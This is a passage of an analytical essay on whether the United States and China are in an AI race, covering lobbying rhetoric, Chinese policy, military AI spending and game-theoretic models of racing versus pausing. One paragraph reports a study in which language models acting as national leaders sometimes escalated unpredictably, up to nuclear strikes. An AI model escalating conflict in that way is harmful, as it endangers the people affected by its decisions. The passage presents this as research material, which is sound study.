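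"When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu and two colleagues, traces how the industry has used the story of a race with China. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the same research. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind China.

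The practice grew with the industry. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government and relax copyright rules on training data. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

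Politicians of both American parties talk about winning the AI race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that she wanted to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who testified there, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls talk of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them the patronage of their own government and possibly of others.

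This is convincing evidence that companies profit from talk of a race, but that talk could still be true. Companies also use the idea of winning to defend opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that America wins, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The idea's popularity among lobbyists is therefore a poor guide to what Beijing wants.

Amodei's position is also hard to explain for anyone who thinks the race story is only an excuse for deregulation, because he called for a slowdown in the same essay in which he wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He concluded that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead, which is about half a year on current estimates. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country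 can lead in models and trail in robots, factories or energy, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain which lead would let China dominate which countries. This is a fair objection to Amodei's reasoning, but it doesn't give us reason to doubt his sincerity.

The story also had some basis in fact from the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself acknowledged in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI. The paper warned that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The claim that China is sprinting towards superintelligence is fiction, but that word is too strong for the claim that China wants to be ahead in AI.

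### Why the sceptics could still be wrong

A government that wanted to surprise its rival would not announce its plans. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the American public until the bombing of Hiroshima, though Soviet spies knew about it. China has shown small signs of secrecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a news report that in early 2025 the Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

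China would have difficulty hiding a large AI project because the project would need so many chips. The country appears to have about a fifth as much compute as the United States. If the state took enough of it to match the scale of American projects, Chinese developers and their customers would feel the shortage, and foreign analysts would probably hear about it. A project that used little compute could stay hidden, but it would have to find a route to superintelligence that takes less compute than any route an American company is known to have found.

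The contrast between adoption and frontier research may also be overstated. A company that sells AI to factories earns money and collects data, and it can use both to build a better model that will win more customers. Moonshot and Z.ai came within months of the American frontier while the government's main policy was about adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other areas, and in Transformer its author, Kyle Chan, lists efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Progress in any of these could also improve general ability. So far, though, the earnings have been small. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 would not have paid for one large American data centre.

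This reply matters even if Beijing has never thought about superintelligence. An American official who fears what China could do with such a system has little reason to care whether the Chinese government planned it or Chinese companies built it while trying to sell software.

Aims can also change quickly, which is the best reason not to rely on China's present ones. The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic programme during the Second World War. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge of a crash programme, and four years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that China will watch American progress closely and argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once AI automates AI research. If Chinese leaders saw that happening, they might lose interest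 in steady adoption within weeks.

China's leaders could not obtain new chips that fast, but they could order companies to hand over their existing chips and best researchers. A one-party state could do this more easily than most governments. A Chinese decision to race would therefore change who controls the country's existing compute before it increased the total amount.

Judging by the public evidence, Beijing wants to lead in AI as an industry and stay close to the frontier. It treats AGI as a research subject, while some Chinese companies aim to build superintelligence. If that is right, Beijing would give up less than Americans tend to assume by agreeing to forbid only superintelligence, but a limit on all frontier models could damage its main plan for the economy.

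### How the story could come true

Even if Beijing is not racing now, the American belief that it is could push it into starting. Officials in Washington who believe China is racing restrict its access to chips and speak openly of dominance. Chinese leaders who see this may doubt that superintelligence is near, but they have to consider that the Americans could be right. If they prepare for that possibility, Washington could take their preparations as proof that China was racing all along.

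Parts of this sequence are already visible. Liu and Widder found that Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the chip restrictions as an attempt to strangle the country's industrial development and argued that they only forced Chinese companies to innovate on their own. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

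The story of a race can also weaken people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line, which declared a race for dominance. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails to make their case. This is one remark at one conference, but it is plausible that officials who favour caution lose influence when their opponents can point to a rival that has said it won't be cautious.

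Beijing has not yet responded as the theory predicts. AI Plus came almost three years after the first broad chip controls and still put adoption first, and the Five-Year Plan did the same. The controls clearly strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, but that drive serves its factories and phone makers as well as its AI laboratories. In September 2026, Trump said there would be no second place. Around the same time, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to news of a planned communication channel by saying that China was willing to talk and cooperate. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the ministry was equally polite about the president's new name for AI. Polite statements are easy to make, but a government that wanted to prepare its people for a race would probably have used language more like Trump's.

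### What a Chinese decision to race would look like

Several changes in Beijing's behaviour would suggest that it had started to race. Each could also have a more ordinary cause.

| Change in Beijing | Position so far | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set a date for reaching AGI or superintelligence | The Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore" paths to general AI | They mean general-purpose AI for industry |
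| The state gives most of the best chips to one or two developers | No concerted move by spring 2026 | A shortage of chips forces rationing |
| Leading developers stop releasing their best models | Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, though Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access | Companies want more revenue, or fear misuse by hackers |
| Security agencies restrict researchers' travel and publications | Officials advised AI leaders in 2025 against visiting the United States | Officials fear arrests or theft of trade secrets |
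| Regulators relax safety rules and cite American competition | China has a formal system of AI regulation | A weak economy makes all regulation less popular |

Transferring chips would be the most convincing of these, because it would take compute away from the adoption programme that Beijing has so far put first. Beijing could adopt a new slogan without committing any resources, and closed models would be ambiguous evidence, since American companies close theirs for commercial reasons.

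Timing would also help show whether the American story had helped cause the change. If Beijing pooled its chips soon after an American breakthrough or a new set of controls, and its officials gave that as their reason, the evidence that it had would be strong. If Beijing did so after years of steady preparation that began before those events, the sceptics would have misjudged its aims. Washington would probably conclude in either case that China was racing, and would have little reason to ask when the race began.

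## Military AI in the United States and China

The United States and China would compete in military AI even if nobody ever built AGI. A drone that can find its target after the enemy jams its radio link is useful today, and so is software that sorts satellite images faster than the other side's analysts. An agreement that only forbade superintelligence would therefore leave most of this competition untouched. Military AI is also the part of the rivalry that comes closest to an arms race in the strict sense.

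### American drones

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By 2025, according to Defense One (2026), the initiative had no permanent place in the Pentagon or consistent funding, and Congress was criticising its stalled progress. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026.

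The administration requested about four times as much for drones and autonomy in fiscal 2027 as in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports requests of $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 and $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related logistics in fiscal 2027. The administration also requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, an increase of more than 24,000 per cent. That percentage is misleading because the request brings together all spending on unmanned systems for the first time, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose.

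Congress seems unlikely to provide most of this money. The administration put $350 billion of its defence request into reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, still wanted $50 billion for drones and robots through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). A month later the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft annual bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them (*Defense, 2027*). It lists a few such systems under other headings, but the total is still far below the request. In June the Pentagon's technology chief,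 Emil Michael, had suggested that the department could give up some traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

The reorganisation is moving faster than the funding. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy drones and use them in combat. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The department says it has already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for its operation against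 Iran (Newsroom America, 2026, *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*).

### Frontier models in the Pentagon

The Pentagon also uses the same commercial models as the public. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for office work. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 used it heavily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Officials also plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks.

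The Pentagon already uses other models closer to combat, in classified systems such as Maven, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. Anthropic's models did much of this work until the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes", declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and began replacing the company's models. Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other companies' models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep frontier models out of classified work.

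These numbers are a poor measure of fighting power. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department did not have enough compute and needed smaller models suited to each task. This shortage favours small, specialised models over the largest ones.

### China's "intelligentised" warfare

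Chinese strategists describe three stages in the modernisation of war. Mechanised armies rely on engines and armour, "informatised" ones on sensors, networks and precision weapons, and "intelligentised" ones on AI for everything from reconnaissance to command. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligentised war was approaching, and the Communist Party has since told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to pursue all three stages together, with a milestone in 2027, the army's centenary. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow, so that commanders would have to leave more decisions to machines.

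China publishes no budget for military AI, so outsiders study the PLA's purchasing notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers that won more than one contract were outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. The two studies collected their contracts differently, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate, and neither could count secret purchases.

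The PLA uses commercial models too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft built to fly alongside fighters. The parade didn't establish whether the PLA has these weapons in large numbers or whether their software works. China's capacity to build more is easier to judge, since its companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones.

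### Applying the tests

The United States and China clearly meet Huntington's requirement of conflicting aims, above all over Taiwan. The pace of spending is harder to judge. Wallace's test requires both sides' military budgets to grow by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace considered normal but below his threshold.

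The American request of $1.5 trillion is 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Without the money sought through reconciliation, it would be about 9 per cent larger, or perhaps 18 per cent if Congress accepts the Senate Appropriations Committee's proposed addition of $92 billion. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its proposal the largest annual defence appropriation in American history, adjusted for inflation, but puts it at 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

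So China's total military spending is growing too slowly to meet the test. Spending on military AI alone might meet it. The United States quadrupled its budget request for autonomous systems, but it may not spend the amount requested, and no Chinese figure exists for comparison.

### Richardson's model

Even two fast build-ups would not make a race if neither side was reacting to the other. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the standard model of such reactions:

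dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h represent grievances and ambitions that would make each country arm even against an unarmed rival.

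Suppose country Y adds one unit of arms. The level at which X would stop building then rises by k/a, which in turn raises Y's own stopping level by k/a times l/b. If this product is less than one, that is, if kl is less than ab, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the build-up settles. If it is more than one, each round is larger and the build-up grows without limit.

The numbers below are invented. Both countries start by spending $20 billion a year on military AI, with a = b = 0.3, and change their spending once a year. In the first two cases, g = h = 5. In the third, neither country reacts to the other, but both have stronger reasons of their own to arm (g = h = 9).

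| Year | Weak reaction (k = l = 0.2) | Strong reaction (k = l = 0.4) | No reaction (k = l = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 34.7 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 32.3 | 62.7 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 39.5 | 131.6 | 29.7 |
| Eventually | 50 | No limit | 30 |

If both countries react weakly (0.2), kl is 0.04, which is below ab (0.09), and each country's spending settles at $50 billion. If both react strongly (0.4), kl is 0.16 and spending never settles. One country reacting weakly can be enough to prevent this. If X reacts strongly and Y weakly, kl is 0.08 and spending settles, but at $350 billion for X and $250 billion for Y.

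The first and third cases are almost identical for two years. An analyst who saw only those years could not tell whether the two countries were reacting to each other or carrying out their own plans. The American drone build-up is not much more than two years old. The model also leaves out deliberate choice. Richardson wrote that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

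### Whether each side is reacting

Some American programmes are a response to China. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who announced Replicator, said it was meant to overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and people. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists China first among the adversaries its bill is meant to deter. Stanley answered calls for an AI slowdown by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

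The newer and larger American plans have other causes as well. Hegseth justified the Autonomous Warfare Command by citing the lessons of Ukraine, and Vincent's (2026) account of his speech, in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, does not mention China. Even if China had no military AI, the US Air Force and Army would want their own drones, and defences against drones, after seeing cheap ones used in Ukraine and the Middle East. They might need fewer long-range drones for the Pacific.

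Kania describes PLA thinkers closely following the Pentagon's 2014 "Third Offset Strategy", which sought a new military advantage through robotics and autonomy. But China's official military budget kept growing at the same rate after the US launched its Replicator drone program, and that looks more like a long-term plan than a reaction. Beijing could still have moved money towards AI within that budget without outsiders noticing.

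The United States and China are at most in the early stages of a military AI arms race. There is good evidence that each side reacts to the other in the kinds of weapons it wants, but the evidence is weak for the amounts it buys. Each military studies the other's ideas and tries to counter them, but domestic politics and wars elsewhere have influenced the pace of the American build-up at least as much as rivalry with China has.

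### Why AI is hard to count

The Washington Naval Treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. A battleship took years to build, and a foreign naval attaché could see roughly how big it was. Inspectors could in principle count drones, but they would learn little from the count about the software that lets drones recognise targets or fly as a swarm. An update could also change that software in every drone overnight.

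In their chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military AI is hard to inspect because it is so closely mixed with civilian AI. Nuclear weapons depend on visible facilities with few other uses, whereas a military AI system may be functionally identical to a commercial one. Inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments and companies instead make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Armies that gain from surprise would not want this, so it would help only where armies want their rivals to recognise their AI.

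Miscounting arms can itself speed up a build-up, because each country reacts to what it thinks the other has. If both countries in the weak-reaction example overestimate each other's arms by half, their effective reactions rise from 0.2 to 0.3, even though neither has become more hostile. Then kl equals ab, and spending grows by $5 billion every year without end.

### Faster decisions in a crisis

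Faster detection can make a cautious move look like preparation for an attack. If one country's software can find mobile missile launchers within minutes instead of hours, the other country has to move its launchers earlier in a crisis to keep them safe. The first country's software detects the movement, and its commanders have less time to find out whether the other country is preparing to attack.

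Rendall and colleagues fear that this pressure could extend to nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of them, but a weaker country that was losing ground might be tempted to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand". Hidden cyberattacks are also dangerous because they could lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, if one did not know that the other had disabled some of its weapons.

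AI could also make crises safer. It doesn't tire or panic, and it might correct some of the misjudgements that lead to war. There is little direct evidence either way. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models as leaders of imaginary countries, with options that ranged from talks to nuclear strikes. All five sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now obsolete and had no human commanders to overrule them, so the results are a reason to test military AI but don't predict how it would behave in a real crisis.

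Chinese experts have similar worries. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed 59 articles from Chinese journals and found concern about unreliable systems, poor data and unintended escalation. Both militaries therefore have a selfish reason to limit what their AI systems may do.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so any major military power can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed 11 principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but by December 2026 they had not agreed on any binding rules.

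In 2018, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its narrow definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so a drone with a working off switch would be exempt. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and bans no type of weapon. Each government can therefore support human control, as Trump and Xi did in November, without cancelling any weapons it plans to buy.

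A stricter rule would be hard to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and its owner could remove the requirement in wartime by changing the software. Limits on visible behavior, such as where armed drones may patrol or how close they may come to the other side's ships, would be easier to enforce.

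## Why two countries may race when both would rather stop

Two rivals can keep racing even when both want to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that these answers suggest each company would slow down only if its rivals did.

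The two governments could be in a trust dilemma, where each would stop if it trusted the other to stop too. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt that the other will turn up. In that case, a treaty only has to convince each side that the other will comply. But the governments could instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race whatever the other did, so a treaty has to reduce the gain from cheating.

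### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes a game that can take either form. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

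Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. These numbers are invented. If c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by accelerating. It gets 7 rather than 6 if China holds back, and 5 rather than 3 if China accelerates. The same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 5, although both could have had 6 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The next case raises c to 3 and changes nothing else.

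| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If a country expects its rival to hold back, it now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 6 instead of 5. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Both countries holding back and both accelerating are therefore stable outcomes, because neither country gains by changing course alone. This is the trust dilemma, which Abraham and her colleagues call a coordination game.

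The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the cost c rises above the expected gain from speeding up alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example. It could also become one if coming first were worth less, or if cutting corners gave a country less of a head start.

The payoffs also show how much trust the second game requires. Holding back is better only if the chance that the rival will hold back is at least the gain from speeding up divided by c, which measures the danger. The minimum chance is two-thirds when c is 3, a half when c is 4 and a fifth when c is 10. So as the danger grows, each country needs less trust in the other to justify holding back.

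In this game, a country that holds back alone loses part of its chance of winning without becoming any safer, because both countries face the full danger once either one accelerates.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the danger in the same way. If Washington instead rated the danger at 3 and Beijing rated it at 1, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did. Washington, knowing this, would accelerate too, so the less worried government would decide the outcome.

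### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can choose how many precautions to skip, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard account of how many they will. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

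A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more ability matters compared with taking risks.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. If there are n teams and all are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

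se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More hostility or more teams means less safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
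|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's ability is known, even a very strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of hostility between the teams. At maximum hostility (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

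There are exceptions. If ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be weak. If ability matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's ability than to know only their own.

This account would be worrying if it applied directly to the United States and China, because they are hostile to each other, their public AI models are only months apart, and each knows fairly well how far along the other is. But in this account the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck.

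### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the same idea to two states and let the weaker one sometimes win. If k is a state's ability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × (own k − rival's k)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10.

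More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, the race is safer when states know each other's ability than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness (m) is above about 6. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and a leader with a close rival has less to gain by cutting corners when luck may decide the race.

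The missile and satellite races of the 1950s suggest that either secrecy or openness can be dangerous, depending on how wide the gap between rivals really is. The United States couldn't check Soviet boasts about missiles, so American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the case of Sputnik, the gap was narrow and the danger came from openness. The launch publicly showed that the Soviet Union was close and slightly ahead, which made Washington speed up a satellite programme that had been a low priority.

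The pressure to race may grow as the end gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work fairly well. It spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, even though some of its scientists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, governments will be most tempted to cut corners when the systems are most powerful.

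Two other results are relevant to the United States and China. If one state cares less about disasters, its rival also becomes less careful, because it has to keep up. If experiments by the state that loses the race can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

Hostility may also determine what a country does when it is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and his colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap makes a race between mild rivals safer but a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. So a large American lead would not necessarily calm a Chinese government that expected defeat to be disastrous.

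### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a disaster is never worse than a victory by the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption. They also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, which they think is closer to how governments decide. They ask how bad losing control would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to be in each country's own interest.

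| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's lead in its ability to build superintelligence | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| C | The cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1 | To be found |
| σ | Uncertainty, or how easily luck can overturn a lead | 0.1 |
| s | The chance that the winner keeps control | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

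If W is 1, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a loss of control −C. So if C is 2, going from a safe defeat to a loss of control is twice as bad as going from a safe victory to a safe defeat.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while the other pauses improves its position by 1 − s, or 0.15. Dividing this by σ gives B, which is 1.5 in the example. A country should pause when C is at least as high as the relevant threshold:

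- The leader joins a pause: W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- The follower joins a pause: W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1
- The leader pauses alone: sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- The follower pauses alone: sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1

For two equal countries, the first threshold is a C of about 1.6. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which gives an expected value of 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but a win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C. The product of the two falls below 0.5 when C is above the threshold, so racing against a paused rival is then worse than pausing.

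Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds without listing their values. Putting the example's numbers into the formulas gives these results:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader joins a pause | Follower joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Follower pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

At parity, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1.6 and in a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. In the trust dilemma, each country needs less confidence that the other will pause as C rises, from about 79 per cent when C is 2 to 48 per cent when it is 3 and 20 per cent when it is 5.

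A country with a wide lead may be willing to pause even if its rival races. A lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that a country gains by racing, so a leader that pauses alone is still slightly ahead and wins 62 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a country that pauses alone at parity. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and his colleagues call "Subversion".

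A wide lead favours restraint by the leader alone, while parity allows a mutual pause at a lower level of catastrophic damage (C). But at parity, racing is also stable when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, so the countries may get stuck racing. With a lead of 0.2, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome once C passes 3.6. The leader would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower knows this, so neither has to trust the other.

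Nobody knows how many months or chips a lead of 0.2 corresponds to. The United States has a small lead over China in public models and a large one in compute, so the two countries could fall anywhere in this table.

The thresholds fall if winning matters less (lower W) or luck matters more (higher σ). At parity, lowering W to 0.7 puts the threshold at 0.8 for a mutual pause to hold and 5.9 for a lone pause to be worthwhile. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. The hardest government to persuade to pause will be one that thinks superintelligence would bring lasting dominance and that the bigger programme is sure to get there first.

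### A pause that still has a winner

The most serious problem with this model is that a country that "pauses" is, in effect, still running a slower and perfectly safe programme. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins. Roussel and his colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula always produces a winner.

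A real moratorium would work differently. Suppose a country that stops cannot win, and a mutual halt is worth 0.5 to each country. A country that broke the halt would be certain to win and would get 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C passes about 2.3. Above that level, both countries would keep to the halt, however large the lead.

Under these assumptions, a country would never gain by stopping alone, even if C were 1,000, because it would give up its own chance of winning and still face the 15 per cent risk from its rival's system. The model therefore gives a leader reason to build superintelligence slowly and carefully on its own, but not to stop. The case for a mutual moratorium still holds after the change, though it depends on how much each government values the present balance of power. If a halt were worth only 0.4, C would have to reach 3 for that case to hold.

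### The fixed 15 per cent risk

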